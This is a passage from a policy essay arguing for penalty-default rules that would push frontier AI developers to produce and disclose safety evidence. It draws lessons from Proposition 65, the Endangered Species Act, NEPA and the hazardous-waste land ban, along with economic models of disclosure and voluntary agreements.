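Wagner (2004) argues in *Commons Ignorance* that American environmental law has given companies good reason not to study the harm they might be causing. Most of the laws did not require such study, and a company that volunteered bad news was more likely to face fines and new restrictions than to be rewarded. In 1997 the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, found that 71 percent of the chemicals produced in the largest volumes lacked the minimum toxicity data that the OECD asks for. The chemical industry's own trade association sampled 100 chemicals and still found too little data for 33 of them.

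Wagner, drawing on the legal scholar Mary Lyndon, explains why companies leave such gaps. Safety tests are expensive and seldom prove whether a product is safe. Customers rarely pay more because a manufacturer says its product is safe. Bad results also hurt a company more than good results help it. A chemical that gives rats cancer is a problem for its maker, but one that doesn't may still harm people in some other way.

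Liability law can add to the problem. People who sue a company usually have to prove that its product harmed them, and the company's own research may be their best evidence. A Kansas court awarded punitive damages against A. H. Robins, the maker of the Dalkon Shield contraceptive, on evidence that the company had dropped or concealed studies with unfavourable results and burned hundreds of documents.

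Wagner also describes laws that put a company at a disadvantage for its ignorance. Makers of pesticides and some other hazardous products must run prescribed toxicity tests to get or keep their products on the market. Courts have sometimes required a defendant to prove that it did not cause a harm, when the defendant was in the best position to know. Both resemble a fallback rule, since a company that produces no evidence loses access to the market or loses the case.

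Frontier developers know more about their products than the chemical makers did, because they test their models a great deal. A pesticide maker gains nothing by showing that its product is toxic, but an AI test result that worries a regulator may even attract customers, since a model that can find thousands of software flaws is probably also a very good programmer. Wagner's argument applies better to tests where the only possible news is bad, such as whether a developer's filters fail under a long attack.

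### What AI developers publish unprompted

The best recent measurement of AI companies' openness, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers much more than safety. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness about their data, computing power, models and effects on society. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14 and, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, shared nothing about their models' risks or how they reduced them.

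The fall since 2024 is hard to interpret because the researchers changed the indicators and fewer companies took part. In 2024 all 14 companies submitted reports, some of which contained information they had never published. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that only seven companies submitted reports in 2025, and that the researchers compiled the other six themselves. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed how much computing power it used in training, but in 2025 it did not. The models scored, such as Claude 4 and o3, are now well out of date.

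The spread of scores is more informative than the fall. If unravelling worked, a company that scored 14 would look bad enough that it would hurry to publish. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one. IBM's result shows that a company can publish nearly all of this information, though IBM does not make the most capable models and may have less to hide.

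The findings about tests are the most directly relevant to safety. Companies tended to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers could not tell whether a model had solved a problem or remembered the answer.

Milgrom considered a seller who can present only part of his data. The seller shows the most favourable pieces, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. But to judge the data this way, the buyer has to know how many pieces there were. Someone reading a system card, however long, usually cannot know how many tests the developer ran and left out.

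### Matching the rule to the information

Developers do not reveal enough safety information unprompted, so the legislature has to choose a way to obtain it. The alternatives to a fallback rule are plain disclosure orders, inspection, whistleblower protection and liability.

| Information | Example | What works best | What a fallback rule adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held and provable | Incident log | Disclosure order backed by whistleblower protection | Little |
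| Held but hard to prove | Absence of a dangerous capability | Liability for harm the company can pay for; otherwise a fallback rule | A reason to assemble evidence short of proof |
| Not yet produced | Test never run | Mandatory test if lawmakers can specify it; otherwise a fallback rule | A reason to look |
| Dangerous to publish | Way around a safeguard | Confidential inspection | A reason to let inspectors in |

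#### Held and provable

Developers can find their existing incident logs and hand them over at little cost, so a legislature can simply order them to do so. Polinsky and Shavell regard compulsory disclosure as obviously better for information that firms already have. A fallback rule would be clumsy here because a developer that had no incidents would have to prove it to escape the default, which is harder than reporting an incident that did happen.

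Outsiders may not know that a report is missing, as with OpenAI's wiki incident. Whistleblower protection is probably the best remedy, because several employees usually know about a serious incident and only one of them has to report it. Inspectors can compare a company's logs with its reports, but they are not there every day. Liability often doesn't help, since nobody sues over a near miss that injured no one. A developer could also get around the order by keeping poor logs, so the order should cover what developers must record as well as report.

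A legislature that orders incident reports should also decide what the regulator will do when one arrives. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* reviews American laws that make companies or agencies publish environmental information but attach no regulatory consequences to what it shows. (The article calls these laws "information-forcing", which is not how Karkkainen uses the term.) Congress created the most famous of them, the Toxics Release Inventory, in 1986, and many scholars credited it with reducing pollution through publicity alone. The article finds that such laws often fail to change behaviour, and that those that work through legal mechanisms show the most promise.

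#### Held but hard to prove

A developer may sincerely believe that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. If testers try to get such help and fail, they have shown only that their methods did not work, though a single success would prove the developer wrong. An order to disclose therefore produces little more than the developer's opinion, and a whistleblower may be able to add only a different opinion.

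Grossman treated claims like this separately. A buyer cannot easily check how well a car is built but can see when it breaks down, so a seller who knows the car is sound can offer a warranty against breakdowns. Liability works like a compulsory warranty. A developer that must pay for all the harm its model does has reason to act on what it privately believes, even if it could never convince a regulator. Polinsky and Shavell find that making disclosure compulsory makes no difference under strict liability, where a company must pay however careful it was. Customers are compensated either way, and the product's price reflects its risk.

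This works only if the company can pay. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares frontier AI to nuclear power, where an accident could cost more than the whole industry could cover. American law has capped liability for nuclear accidents since 1957. Kierans and colleagues still see a use for liability, because companies can reduce their exposure by documenting their precautions well. But a developer that can lose no more than it owns has too little reason to worry about a disaster that would cost ten times as much.

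A fallback rule is better for dangers on that scale, provided that the agency lets developers leave the default on something short of proof, such as good evidence that skilled testers tried hard and failed. If the agency required proof, no developer could leave the default, and it would amount to a ban.

Inspectors can also run their own tests. But in the model in Plambeck and Taylor's *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* (2015), a regulator's tests crowd out those of competitors, who want a rival's faulty product blocked from sale, and companies may then make less effort to comply. Relying on competitors works best in industries with a moderate number of firms that have strong brands and high quality, which describes frontier AI fairly well. However, rivals can test only the models that a developer has released.

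#### Not yet produced

A fallback rule has its clearest advantage when the information does not exist yet. A developer that has run no test can obey a disclosure order by handing over nothing. A whistleblower could report that managers had decided against a test, but would have no result to pass on. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious safety problems persisted even though the formal procedures were in order.

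Wagner explains why liability helps less than it might. Strict liability removes ignorance as a defence, but injured people may still need the company's research to prove what harmed them.

The main alternative to a fallback rule is to make specific tests mandatory. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, and mattress makers to expose mattresses to a flame for 30 minutes. But Polinsky and Shavell note that the bicycle rule leaves out heavier riders and the durability of brake cables, and that the mattress rule leaves out toxic smoke. A list of tests for AI would develop similar gaps faster, because developers release models with new abilities every few months. A legislature that can name the right test should require it. A fallback rule is more useful for dangers that the developer is more likely than the legislature to think of, since the developer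 then has to persuade the agency that it looked for the right dangers.

What developers suspect before they test also matters. Shavell had found, in an earlier model of an asset sale, that compulsory disclosure gives the ideal result if buyer and seller start out equally informed. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, show that it no longer does when the seller knows more from the start. A frontier developer usually knows more, and one whose engineers suspect a serious weakness may be the least willing to test for it. Under a fallback rule, it can still refuse to test, but its model stays restricted.

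#### Dangerous to publish

Some safety information would do harm if everyone could read it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a transparency-security trade-off, in which openness makes companies accountable but can also help people who would exploit what they learn. A full list of the unrepaired software flaws that Mythos Preview found, for example, would have been very useful to criminals. Detailed test transcripts can also be hazardous. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that companies black out sensitive passages that are not central to the results and restrict who may see high-risk reports.

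Unravelling cannot bring this information out, because a developer always has a respectable reason for withholding it. An order to publish it would be dangerous. A lawsuit might expose the details in open court, and a whistleblower who went to the press could cause the harm that the secrecy was meant to prevent. Confidential inspection works best, since experts can read the transcripts at the developer's offices and the regulator can publish a conclusion without the details. The public then has to trust the inspectors, which is a problem if they are too lenient.

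Inspectors also need access to the model, which the European Commission failed to get for Anthropic's Mythos in the spring of 2026. If the law had restricted Mythos until an agency examined it, Anthropic would have had a reason to request the inspection.

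## Setting the default's terms and the exit, with lessons from three US environmental laws

A legislature that chooses a fallback rule must decide how harsh the default should be, how certain it should be that the default will apply to a company that stays silent, and what a company must do to get out of it. Three American environmental laws differ on these points. They also show how a default can lose its force, because judges and federal officials have weakened all three since 2020.

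### Proposition 65: a vague duty with an exact way out

California voters passed Proposition 65 in 1986. The state keeps a list of chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm, and a year after a chemical joins the list, businesses must give a "clear and reasonable warning" to anyone they expose to it. Only businesses with fewer than ten employees are exempt. The rest face penalties of up to $2,500 a day for each violation, or about $900,000 over a year, and any private person can sue if the state does not.

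A business need not warn anyone if it can prove that the exposure poses "no significant risk". For a carcinogen, that means no more than one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people exposed for a lifetime. Karkkainen describes a case in which plaintiffs sued dentists who had not warned patients about the mercury in their fillings. The plaintiffs offered no evidence that the fillings did harm, but a court held that the dentists had to prove that the risk was insignificant.

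An ordinary factory often could not carry out the necessary risk assessment, and opponents could dispute the result in court. Giving a warning also carried some legal risk. A factory that released a listed chemical into the air had to work out which neighbourhoods it affected and choose between signs, newspaper advertisements and letters. Juries decided whether it had done enough, and plaintiffs won cases against factories that had issued warnings.

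The law also lets a state agency publish an exposure threshold for each chemical. A business that keeps exposures below the threshold does not have to give a warning and is safe from lawsuits. The agency is not required to set any thresholds, so businesses had an unusual reason to help it do so. They supplied data on toxicity and exposure that most pollution laws give companies reason to withhold, and they helped justify and defend the resulting thresholds. California set nearly 300 of them, more quickly and cheaply than conventional regulators do. A review panel concluded that, by federal standards, the state had made "100 years of progress" in assessing chemical hazards.

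Karkkainen, relying heavily on David Roe, a co-author of the law, attributes this speed largely to industry's cooperation. The state's own scientists may also have contributed. Cranor writes in *Information Generation and Use Under Proposition 65* that a state committee he sat on recommended in 1991 that California calculate each listed carcinogen's potency. California can also list a chemical because another respected body, such as the US Environmental Protection Agency, has already identified it as a hazard. By 2006 the list had 502 carcinogens and 277 reproductive toxicants.

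Although the duty is vague, a company cannot safely just declare that it complies, because anyone can challenge that claim in court and the company must then prove it.

### Lower emissions and too many warnings

Roe's figures, which Karkkainen cites, show that emissions of carcinogens into the air fell by 85 percent in California between 1988 and 1997, and by 50 percent nationally. If California had only matched the national rate, its 1997 emissions would have been more than three times as high. But how much of the difference was due to Proposition 65 is uncertain. Ordinary pollution standards, a federal inventory of toxic releases and changing attitudes in industry also pushed emissions down. The inventory applied in every state, so it does not by itself explain why California did better, but the state's other pollution rules might. Cranor, who admires the law, also thought someone would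 need to compare California's reductions with those in other states.

Later research has looked for effects that are harder to count. In *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law*, Polsky and Schwarzman (2020) drew on archives and interviews with companies and found that Proposition 65 helped buyers get information about ingredients from reluctant suppliers. They also found that activity under the law led to new restrictions on heavy metals in jewellery, phthalates in plastic toys and lead in wheel-balancing weights. This is good evidence that the law brought out information, some of which never passed through a regulator. It does not show that the benefits exceeded the costs. Polsky and Schwarzman acknowledge that they did not try to assess the law's faults, and Polsky had litigated Proposition 65 cases for the state.

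The law's main fault is that signs are so cheap. A business that gives an adequate warning has complied and need not find out how large the exposure is. Suppose the owner of a parking garage could spend $5,000 on testing the air or $50 on a sign. Unless the sign drives customers away, the owner will buy the sign, and nobody will learn whether the air is dangerous. Some manufacturers found the label embarrassing enough to remove lead from taps, crystal glasses and the foil on wine bottles. But each business that warns as a precaution makes the next warning less embarrassing, and Polsky and Schwarzman describe warnings on shelves and in garages "everywhere" in California. If AI developers could opt out of a default by attaching a general warning to their models, they would probably all do so.

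The law also made suing profitable. A private person who wins keeps a quarter of the penalties, a share that could come to $228,000 for a single violation lasting a year. Many businesses presumably settle because that costs less than proving in court that an exposure is harmless. By 2017 the law had produced more than 5,000 lawsuits and more than 22,000 formal notices of intent to sue. These private enforcers make the default much more likely to apply, at little cost to the state. But they have reason to choose the cases that pay best, which may not involve the greatest dangers. When coffee seemed likely to need a cancer warning, people ridiculed the idea so much that the state exempted coffee in 2019.

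Attempts to pass similar laws failed in Ohio, New York, Massachusetts, Illinois and Texas. Even so, lawyers at the firm Buchalter suggest in Law360's *How Texas' Protein Powder Probe Reflects Prop 65's Influence* that the list and the safe-harbour numbers could influence enforcement in other states.

### When a warning is compelled speech

Proposition 65 requires businesses to make public statements, which has left it open to challenge under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. The best-known dispute concerned glyphosate, a weedkiller that California listed because an international cancer agency had called it a probable carcinogen. The US Environmental Protection Agency disagreed and called the warning a "false claim". In 2020 a federal judge blocked the warning because the state could not force companies to take a side on a controversial subject, and the Ninth Circuit federal appeals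 court upheld the decision in 2023. In May 2025 another federal judge permanently barred cancer warnings for food containing acrylamide, a chemical found in French fries and potato chips.

California could list chemicals quickly because it relied on other bodies' findings. But when experts disagreed about a chemical, this reliance left the state defending a warning that many of them thought was wrong.

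In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled on two other Californian laws, which require companies to report on climate change. It let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but blocked the requirements to report indirect emissions and financial risks from climate change, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The court found the blocked requirements likely unconstitutional, according to the Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). It seems more willing to accept measurements of a company's own activities than broader estimates and predictions.

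AI companies have begun to bring similar challenges. A district court refused to block a California law that makes developers disclose what is in their training data. The state was defending that decision against xAI on appeal in the summer of 2026, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A fallback rule is probably safer from such challenges if its terms restrict what a silent developer may do and its exit requires confidential evidence, because a developer would then never have to tell the public that its model is dangerous.

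### The Endangered Species Act: an exit that few landowners used

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids anyone to "take" a protected animal, which includes harming it. For about fifty years, federal regulations defined harm to include some kinds of damage to an animal's habitat. A landowner whose property contained a protected bird or butterfly could therefore lose the right to build houses or cut timber there, whatever the cost.

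The exit began with a housing project on San Bruno Mountain, near San Francisco, where rare butterflies lived. The developers offered to build on less of the mountain, turn most of the rest into a reserve, remove invasive plants and pay for the reserve's upkeep. A two-year study had found that the butterflies would lose their habitat even without construction. The US Fish and Wildlife Service liked the offer but had no legal power to accept it, so in 1982 Congress created a permit for landowners who submit an acceptable habitat conservation plan. The plan must limit the damage, and the project must not "appreciably reduce" the species' chances of survival.

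Ten years later the Service had issued only 12 permits, according to Ruhl (2006), in *Default Rule Opt-Outs and Interest Group Shut-Outs*. Karkkainen explains that plans were expensive, the Service had wide discretion to refuse them, and it enforced the ban so inconsistently that a landowner who built quietly would probably get away with it.

Suppose the ban would cost a landowner $10 million if the Service enforced it. A plan costs $1 million to prepare and another $2 million to carry out. If the Service refuses the plan, it will already know about the animals and will certainly enforce the ban. The table shows what the landowner can expect to lose.

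| Chance of enforcement if silent | Chance that the Service approves a plan | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of applying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | $0.5 million | $7 million |
| 5% | 90% | $0.5 million | $3.8 million |
| 60% | 50% | $6 million | $7 million |
| 60% | 90% | $6 million | $3.8 million |

The landowner applies only in the last case. Stronger enforcement is not enough if approval is uncertain, because applying draws attention to the land and a refusal leaves the landowner worse off. An AI developer's cost of exit, *E*, also has to include the chance of being turned down.

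Bruce Babbitt, who became Secretary of the Interior in 1993, changed landowners' calculations. His department listed the California gnatcatcher, a small songbird whose remaining habitat lay in the path of development in San Diego, Orange and Riverside counties. The listing threatened building across one of the fastest-growing parts of the state. Landowners and developers joined local officials and conservationists to draw up regional plans, which set aside thousands of acres and limited building around them. (The plans in San Diego and Orange counties came under a special rule for "threatened" species, which had the same effect as a permit.)

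Babbitt also made habitat plans central to his policy, so applicants could presumably be more confident of approval. The Service had issued about 225 permits by October 1997, and by September 2001 landowners and officials had negotiated more than 360 plans covering 30 million acres. To win approval, landowners had to report what lived and grew on their land and what threatened it, in more detail than federal officials could have gathered themselves. The numbers of permits and plans show that a credible threat can get people to use an exit that had gone unused, but they do not measure whether the species recovered.

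### Losing the default in one rule

On 14 September 2026 the two agencies that enforce the Act withdrew their definitions of harm. The Supreme Court had upheld the wider definition in 1995, but only as one reasonable reading of the statute, under a doctrine that made courts defer to agencies, and it overruled that doctrine in 2024. In the Federal Register's *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026), the agencies say the best reading covers only acts aimed at particular animals. The Service's director told staff that an unintended injury does not count as harm, however serious, according to *DOJ defends rule rescinding ‘harm’ definition* (Fortozo, 2026). Environmental groups and 21 attorneys general have sued. In October the Justice Department asked judges to uphold the change in four cases, the first challenges to reach that stage.

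If the change survives, most private landowners will have little reason to prepare a habitat plan under federal law. Some states have their own protections, and the federal government must still consider habitat when it funds or permits a project. But the agencies estimate that the change will save $361.3 million a year in planning, negotiation and conservation work, which is a rough indication of how much of that work the default had prompted.

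Congress did not have to vote for any of this, because the part of the default that frightened landowners was an agency's definition of one word. Whoever designs a default for AI should therefore put its most important terms in the statute. An agency could still update technical details, such as which tests count, but it could not remove the reason for taking them.

The change also rewarded landowners who had waited. Existing permits remain valid, and land that an owner has legally committed to conservation stays committed even if it is sold, but a neighbour who never came forward may now be free to build. If a legislature seems likely to repeal a default, AI developers may likewise prefer to wait for the repeal. The law could reduce this problem by letting a developer's obligations end if the default is repealed, though that would also end some useful safeguards.

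### The National Environmental Policy Act: promises without checks

Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act, or NEPA, has required federal agencies to write a full environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement must describe the likely damage and the alternatives. Congress expected this information, and the political pressure it would create, to improve the agencies' decisions.

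Agencies often avoid the statement instead. An agency that wants to build a road through a wetland, for example, might promise to restore another wetland nearby. It could then write a much shorter assessment concluding that the road will have no significant impact. Agencies made about 50,000 findings of no significant impact a year in the 1990s. Nobody recorded how many relied on such promises, but in a 1993 survey nine agencies put the share at 11 to 50 percent of their short assessments, and one put it at 95 percent. Others said they rarely or never did this.

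Karkkainen regards this as an accidental penalty default. The statement is so slow and expensive that agencies change their projects to avoid it, which may protect the environment better than a long document would. But the default here is disclosure, so the exit lets an agency disclose less. The agency chooses its remedies without the full study that might have revealed the worst problems or better solutions.

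The agency also decides for itself whether it qualifies for the exit, though a court can review that decision if someone sues. NEPA does not clearly oblige the agency to keep its promises, and courts have disagreed about how firm those promises must be. Neither the statute nor its regulations required anyone to check afterwards whether the promised measures had worked. Karkkainen proposes monitoring finished projects and making agencies do more if the damage is worse than they predicted. A developer that leaves a default by promising safeguards should be treated the same way, because a filter that worked in testing can fail once millions of people are using the model.

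The default has also become milder. In 2023 Congress limited most impact statements to 150 pages and two years. In 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court called NEPA "a purely procedural statute" and told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" about what their reviews cover. Agencies that can write shorter statements and are less afraid of losing in court have less reason to offer improvements to avoid writing one. There may be good reasons to speed up paperwork, but doing so stops it from working as a penalty. Paperwork would be an especially poor penalty for AI developers, because their models can write much of it.

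### Writing the conditions for leaving

Under Proposition 65, California businesses were unsure whether they were complying but knew exactly how to protect themselves from liability, and they sought the exit. The Endangered Species Act banned harm in sweeping terms but left landowners guessing about which plans would be acceptable, and they avoided the exit until Babbitt made the ban credible. An exit should therefore be as predictable as possible. Uncertainty about the default can also push companies to take the exit, but it encourages weak lawsuits and punishes companies that are trying to comply. A clear restriction that developers dislike would give them the same incentive more fairly.

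In *Regulating Opt-Out*, Ayres calls the conditions for leaving a default "altering rules". He illustrates them with a Thai restaurant where he had trouble getting very spicy food. The restaurant seemed to require more words from him than from Asian customers, and when he asked what he should say next time, the server would not tell him. A company dealing with an agency that has broad discretion can likewise be unable to find out what it must do to leave the default.

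Ayres distinguishes conditions that a party must meet from conditions that are sufficient but not required. Under American commercial law, for instance, a seller can exclude the usual promise that goods are of acceptable quality by mentioning "merchantability", but some other phrases also work. California's safe-harbour numbers work similarly, because a business can either rely on the official number or try to prove in some other way that the risk is insignificant. An AI regulator could likewise publish a set of tests that is always enough, so that small developers know what to do, and still accept a more informative method from any developer that has one.

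In most contracts, leaving a default should be easy, but Ayres identifies reasons to make it somewhat harder. One is to ensure that people understand what they are agreeing to, so the law can require them to use clear language or show that they have thought about the matter. It could similarly require a developer to name the dangers it did and did not test for. The law may also make a default "sticky", or deliberately hard to leave, when people outside the contract could suffer. A sticky default suits AI, provided that the difficulty lies in the safety work. A demanding test of a model's safeguards would mostly stop developers with weak safeguards from leaving, whereas an expensive form would mostly stop small developers.

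Ayres also proposes "altering penalties" for people who leave a default in a way the law disfavours. For AI, the most obvious candidate for such a penalty is a developer that submits only the best of several test results. Cancelling its exit would be a fitting penalty because it would put the developer back under the default.

An earlier article, Karkkainen's *Adaptive Ecosystem Management and Regulatory Penalty Defaults* (2003), recommends improving both the default and the standard for leaving it as regulators learn more. To keep the exit predictable, an agency could announce each change months ahead and apply it only to new models.

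### People who are not in the room

Ruhl objects that regulatory exits tend to shut out the public, which may have a large stake in the deal. An ordinary permit usually gives the public a right to see documents, comment and object, and a negotiated plan is attractive partly because it avoids these procedures. Adding them back slows the exit and makes companies lose interest, but the excluded groups may sue if the agency leaves them out.

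Both things happened with the Endangered Species Act. Ruhl quotes a report in which the campaign group Defenders of Wildlife complained that the public usually saw a habitat plan only after the landowner and the government had spent so much on it that they were unlikely to change it. The government responded to such criticism by adding steps. A few years later Michael Bean, a leading environmental advocate, complained about the extra steps in two related programmes for landowners who volunteer to help rare species. After a landowner agreed terms with a local official, other officials would ask for changes, sometimes both before and after the public commented. Bean thought this destroyed landowners' trust.

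Ruhl admits that these are isolated evaluations, and he offers no solution except to say that someone must find new ways to involve the public. Bean suggested collecting other officials' views before making the landowner an offer, and not treating public comments as permission to reopen the whole agreement. A similar approach could work for AI. The public, outside researchers and rival companies could argue about the exit conditions when the agency first writes them. The agency would then only have to decide whether each developer met those conditions, which it could do quickly.

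The agency could still apply good conditions badly, so outsiders also need some way to challenge its decisions. Karkkainen discusses "destabilization rights", which let people outside an arrangement force officials to reconsider it when it is failing. American environmental laws commonly provide such a right by letting citizens sue. For AI, outsiders could have a right to submit new evidence, such as a way around a safeguard that the agency had accepted, and to receive a published answer. Paying them a share of the penalties would attract more evidence but, judging by Proposition 65, it would also attract people who mainly want a settlement.

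Confidentiality makes the problem harder, because outsiders cannot inspect a model's unreleased test results the way neighbours can inspect a forest. Independent experts could inspect the results in confidence and publish their own opinion on whether the developer had met the conditions. Other outsiders would then not have to rely only on the two parties to the deal.

### Penalty or extortion

Some landowners in southern California complained that the supposedly voluntary talks about the gnatcatcher looked like extortion. The government had chosen to list the bird, knowing that this would bring landowners into negotiations, and then asked them for land. Karkkainen acknowledges that the line between a principled penalty default and extortion "is a fine one". In his 2003 article, he also warns that agencies may use such a rule to extract benefits for themselves.

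The agencies that withdrew the definition of harm in 2026 went much further, describing the conservation services that landowners had bought to get permits as "regulatory rents" and calling it "inherently illegitimate" to impose such costs without a basis in law. Commenters had told them that investors had spent about $483 million on habitat for this market. The Department of the Interior (2026) presented the change as an end to "years of federal overreach". Its argument depends on a disputed reading of the statute, but it shows how easily a later government can portray a useful penalty as an abuse.

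American property law offers a way to tell the two apart. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), state officials would let a family rebuild a beach house only if the public could walk across their land. The officials justified restricting construction partly as a way to protect the view of the sea from the road, but a path along the beach would not protect that view. The Supreme Court compared a demand that doesn't serve the restriction's purpose to "an out-and-out plan of extortion". In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), it added that what the government asks for must be roughly proportional to the harm the project would do. These cases protect landowners and may never apply to AI developers, but a legislature could adopt the same two tests in its own rule.

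An agency could then demand evidence about hacking from a developer that wants to escape limits on a model good at hacking. It could not demand a new data centre in a favoured district, a discount for government customers or a change in how the model discusses politics. It would also have to ask less of a developer whose model posed less danger.

The default must also be defensible. If legislators would be horrified to see every developer live under it, officials will hesitate to apply it, and developers will guess as much. The Endangered Species Act came close to having this problem. According to Ruhl, Babbitt turned to habitat plans partly to calm members of Congress who were angry about the Act's "pit bull" qualities. A ban on all use of advanced AI would probably provoke the same anger within days. A rule that kept an untested model off the open internet would be a heavy burden on its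 developer, but officials could leave it in force for years, and it would reduce the danger even if the developer disclosed nothing.

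## Making the default take effect when it should

A legislature can weaken a default by making it more costly, if officials then become much less likely to apply it. Suppose a default would cost a developer $20 million and has an 80 percent chance of being applied. A developer that stays silent then faces an expected cost of $16 million. If the legislature raises the cost to $100 million, and officials become so reluctant to apply the default that the chance drops to 10 percent, the expected cost of silence falls to $10 million.

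For *q* to be high, the default must take effect, it must not be suspended, and officials must notice that a developer is still subject to it and enforce it. If each of these three conditions has an independent 80 percent chance of being met, *q* is only about 51 percent.

Regulators' incentives also change once a default's start date passes. Before then, they want developers to expect the default, because that expectation pushes developers to provide evidence. If a developer stays silent past the date, the threat has already failed, and applying the default means lawsuits, angry customers and a fight with a powerful company. Much of the benefit is that other developers will take the next threat seriously, which an official who will leave the job in two years may not care much about. Developers can foresee this, so they may stay silent from the start. This credibility problem is smaller when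 the default itself reduces danger.

### What the threat of a law is worth

A threat is least certain when the legislature has not yet passed the law. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, studied what a polluter will concede in that situation. In a simple version of their model, one company and one regulator can sign a voluntary agreement to cut pollution. If they fail to agree, the legislature passes a law with probability *p*.

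Let *L* be what the law would cost the company, and *C(a)* the cost of cutting *a* tonnes under an agreement. An agreement is cheaper than a law for the same cut because the company can choose its own methods. The company will sign if

*C(a)* ≤ *pL*.

Let *B(a)* be the public benefit of the cut, and *N* the benefit of the law minus its cost. A regulator that counts the company's costs as well as the public's benefits will sign if

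*B(a)* − *C(a)* ≥ *pN*.

The first condition sets the largest cut the company will accept, and the second sets the smallest the regulator will accept. Their relative bargaining power determines where the agreed cut falls between those limits.

Suppose each tonne cut is worth $40,000 to the public, and cutting *a* tonnes by agreement costs *a*² thousand dollars, so each tonne costs more than the one before. The best cut is then 20 tonnes, which would cost $400,000. A law would also require a 20-tonne cut, but complying would cost $576,000 because the law prescribes the methods.

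| Chance of a law | Smallest cut the regulator accepts | Largest cut the company accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.5 tonnes | 12 tonnes |
| 50% | 3.0 tonnes | 17 tonnes |
| 75% | 4.8 tonnes | 20.8 tonnes |
| 100% | 6.7 tonnes | 24 tonnes |

A regulator with all the bargaining power can get the best cut once the chance of a law reaches about 70 percent. A company with all the bargaining power concedes much less. Even if the law is certain to pass, the company cuts only 6.7 tonnes, because the law is so wasteful that the regulator will accept a small, cheap cut instead.

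In an earlier version, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli found that with a single company, some agreement is always better for both sides than none, so a signed agreement doesn't prove that the threat of a law was strong. When a law is more likely, the agreed cut in pollution is generally larger. If the law is likely enough, the agreement can achieve the best cut, but this isn't guaranteed.

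When several companies face a threat of legislation, each may hope that the others will do enough to prevent it. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that some companies would still join an agreement under an explicit threat of a tax, while others would benefit without joining. A default that applies to each developer separately avoids this problem, since no developer can escape it through another's disclosure.

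Governments may also turn to voluntary agreements because their threats are weak. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) presents a model in which such agreements may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out a tax. If AI developers believe that a legislature is negotiating because it cannot pass a law, they will probably offer a summary of their tests and withhold the transcripts.

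### Three ways to start a default

A default can start on a fixed date, when an official decides to start it, or when the legislature passes a new law. The most important difference is that only a default with a fixed date starts if nobody does anything.

| Trigger | What must happen first | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Nothing | The default applies |
| Official decision | An official must make a finding or write a rule | The default does not apply |
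| New law | The legislature must pass it | The default does not apply |

Suppose a bill to impose a harsh default needs approval from a committee, two chambers and a president, and each has a 70 percent chance of agreeing. The bill has a 24 percent chance of passing, so a threat to pass it is weak. But if the default is already law and starts on a fixed date, its opponents need a new bill to stop it. If that bill has the same odds, the default has a 76 percent chance of taking effect.

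When the trigger depends on an official's decision, the official can act faster than a legislature and can wait for evidence of danger. But an official who wants to avoid a fight can postpone the decision, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the official is being cautious or is just reluctant to act. A legislature can reduce this risk by setting a deadline for the decision and specifying what happens if the official misses it.

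### The American land ban

A statutory hammer is a harsh rule that takes effect automatically on a set date unless something better is in place. The best-known example is the "land ban", which Congress passed in 1984 because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had made hardly any progress in a decade on standards for disposing of hazardous waste. Congress listed categories of waste and set a date for each, after which nobody could dispose of that waste on land without first treating it to an EPA standard. If the EPA had not written the standard by then, companies could not lawfully dispose of the waste on land at all.

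The EPA issued the standards on time for every category, according to Karkkainen. It had a strong reason to, since a ban with no way around it would have seriously disrupted the economy. Delay had previously suited waste companies that disliked regulation, but under the ban it would put them out of business, so they gave the EPA the information it needed and did not obstruct its work. Karkkainen cites the legal scholar Matthew Zinn, who wrote that the ban "made regulatory advocates of regulated firms".

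The evidence that the ban ended the delay is strong, but it does not show that the standards were good. Zinn says companies hoped for "more palatable" rules than the ban, and an agency rushing to meet a deadline and relying on the industry's own data might have been too lenient. The ban never had to take effect, so it is also unclear whether Congress would have let it do so if the EPA had been late.

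Some default rules put no pressure on anyone. Under some American permit schemes, an application is approved automatically if the agency misses its deadline. Karkkainen notes that an agency may not mind this and may let the permit through to save itself work. Automatic approval would be a bad rule for AI, because a developer would gain from slowing the agency down and could submit 10,000 pages of test results shortly before the deadline. The default that pushes developers to disclose should instead stay in force while the agency reviews what they submit.

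### Clean air and the limits of an agency's capacity

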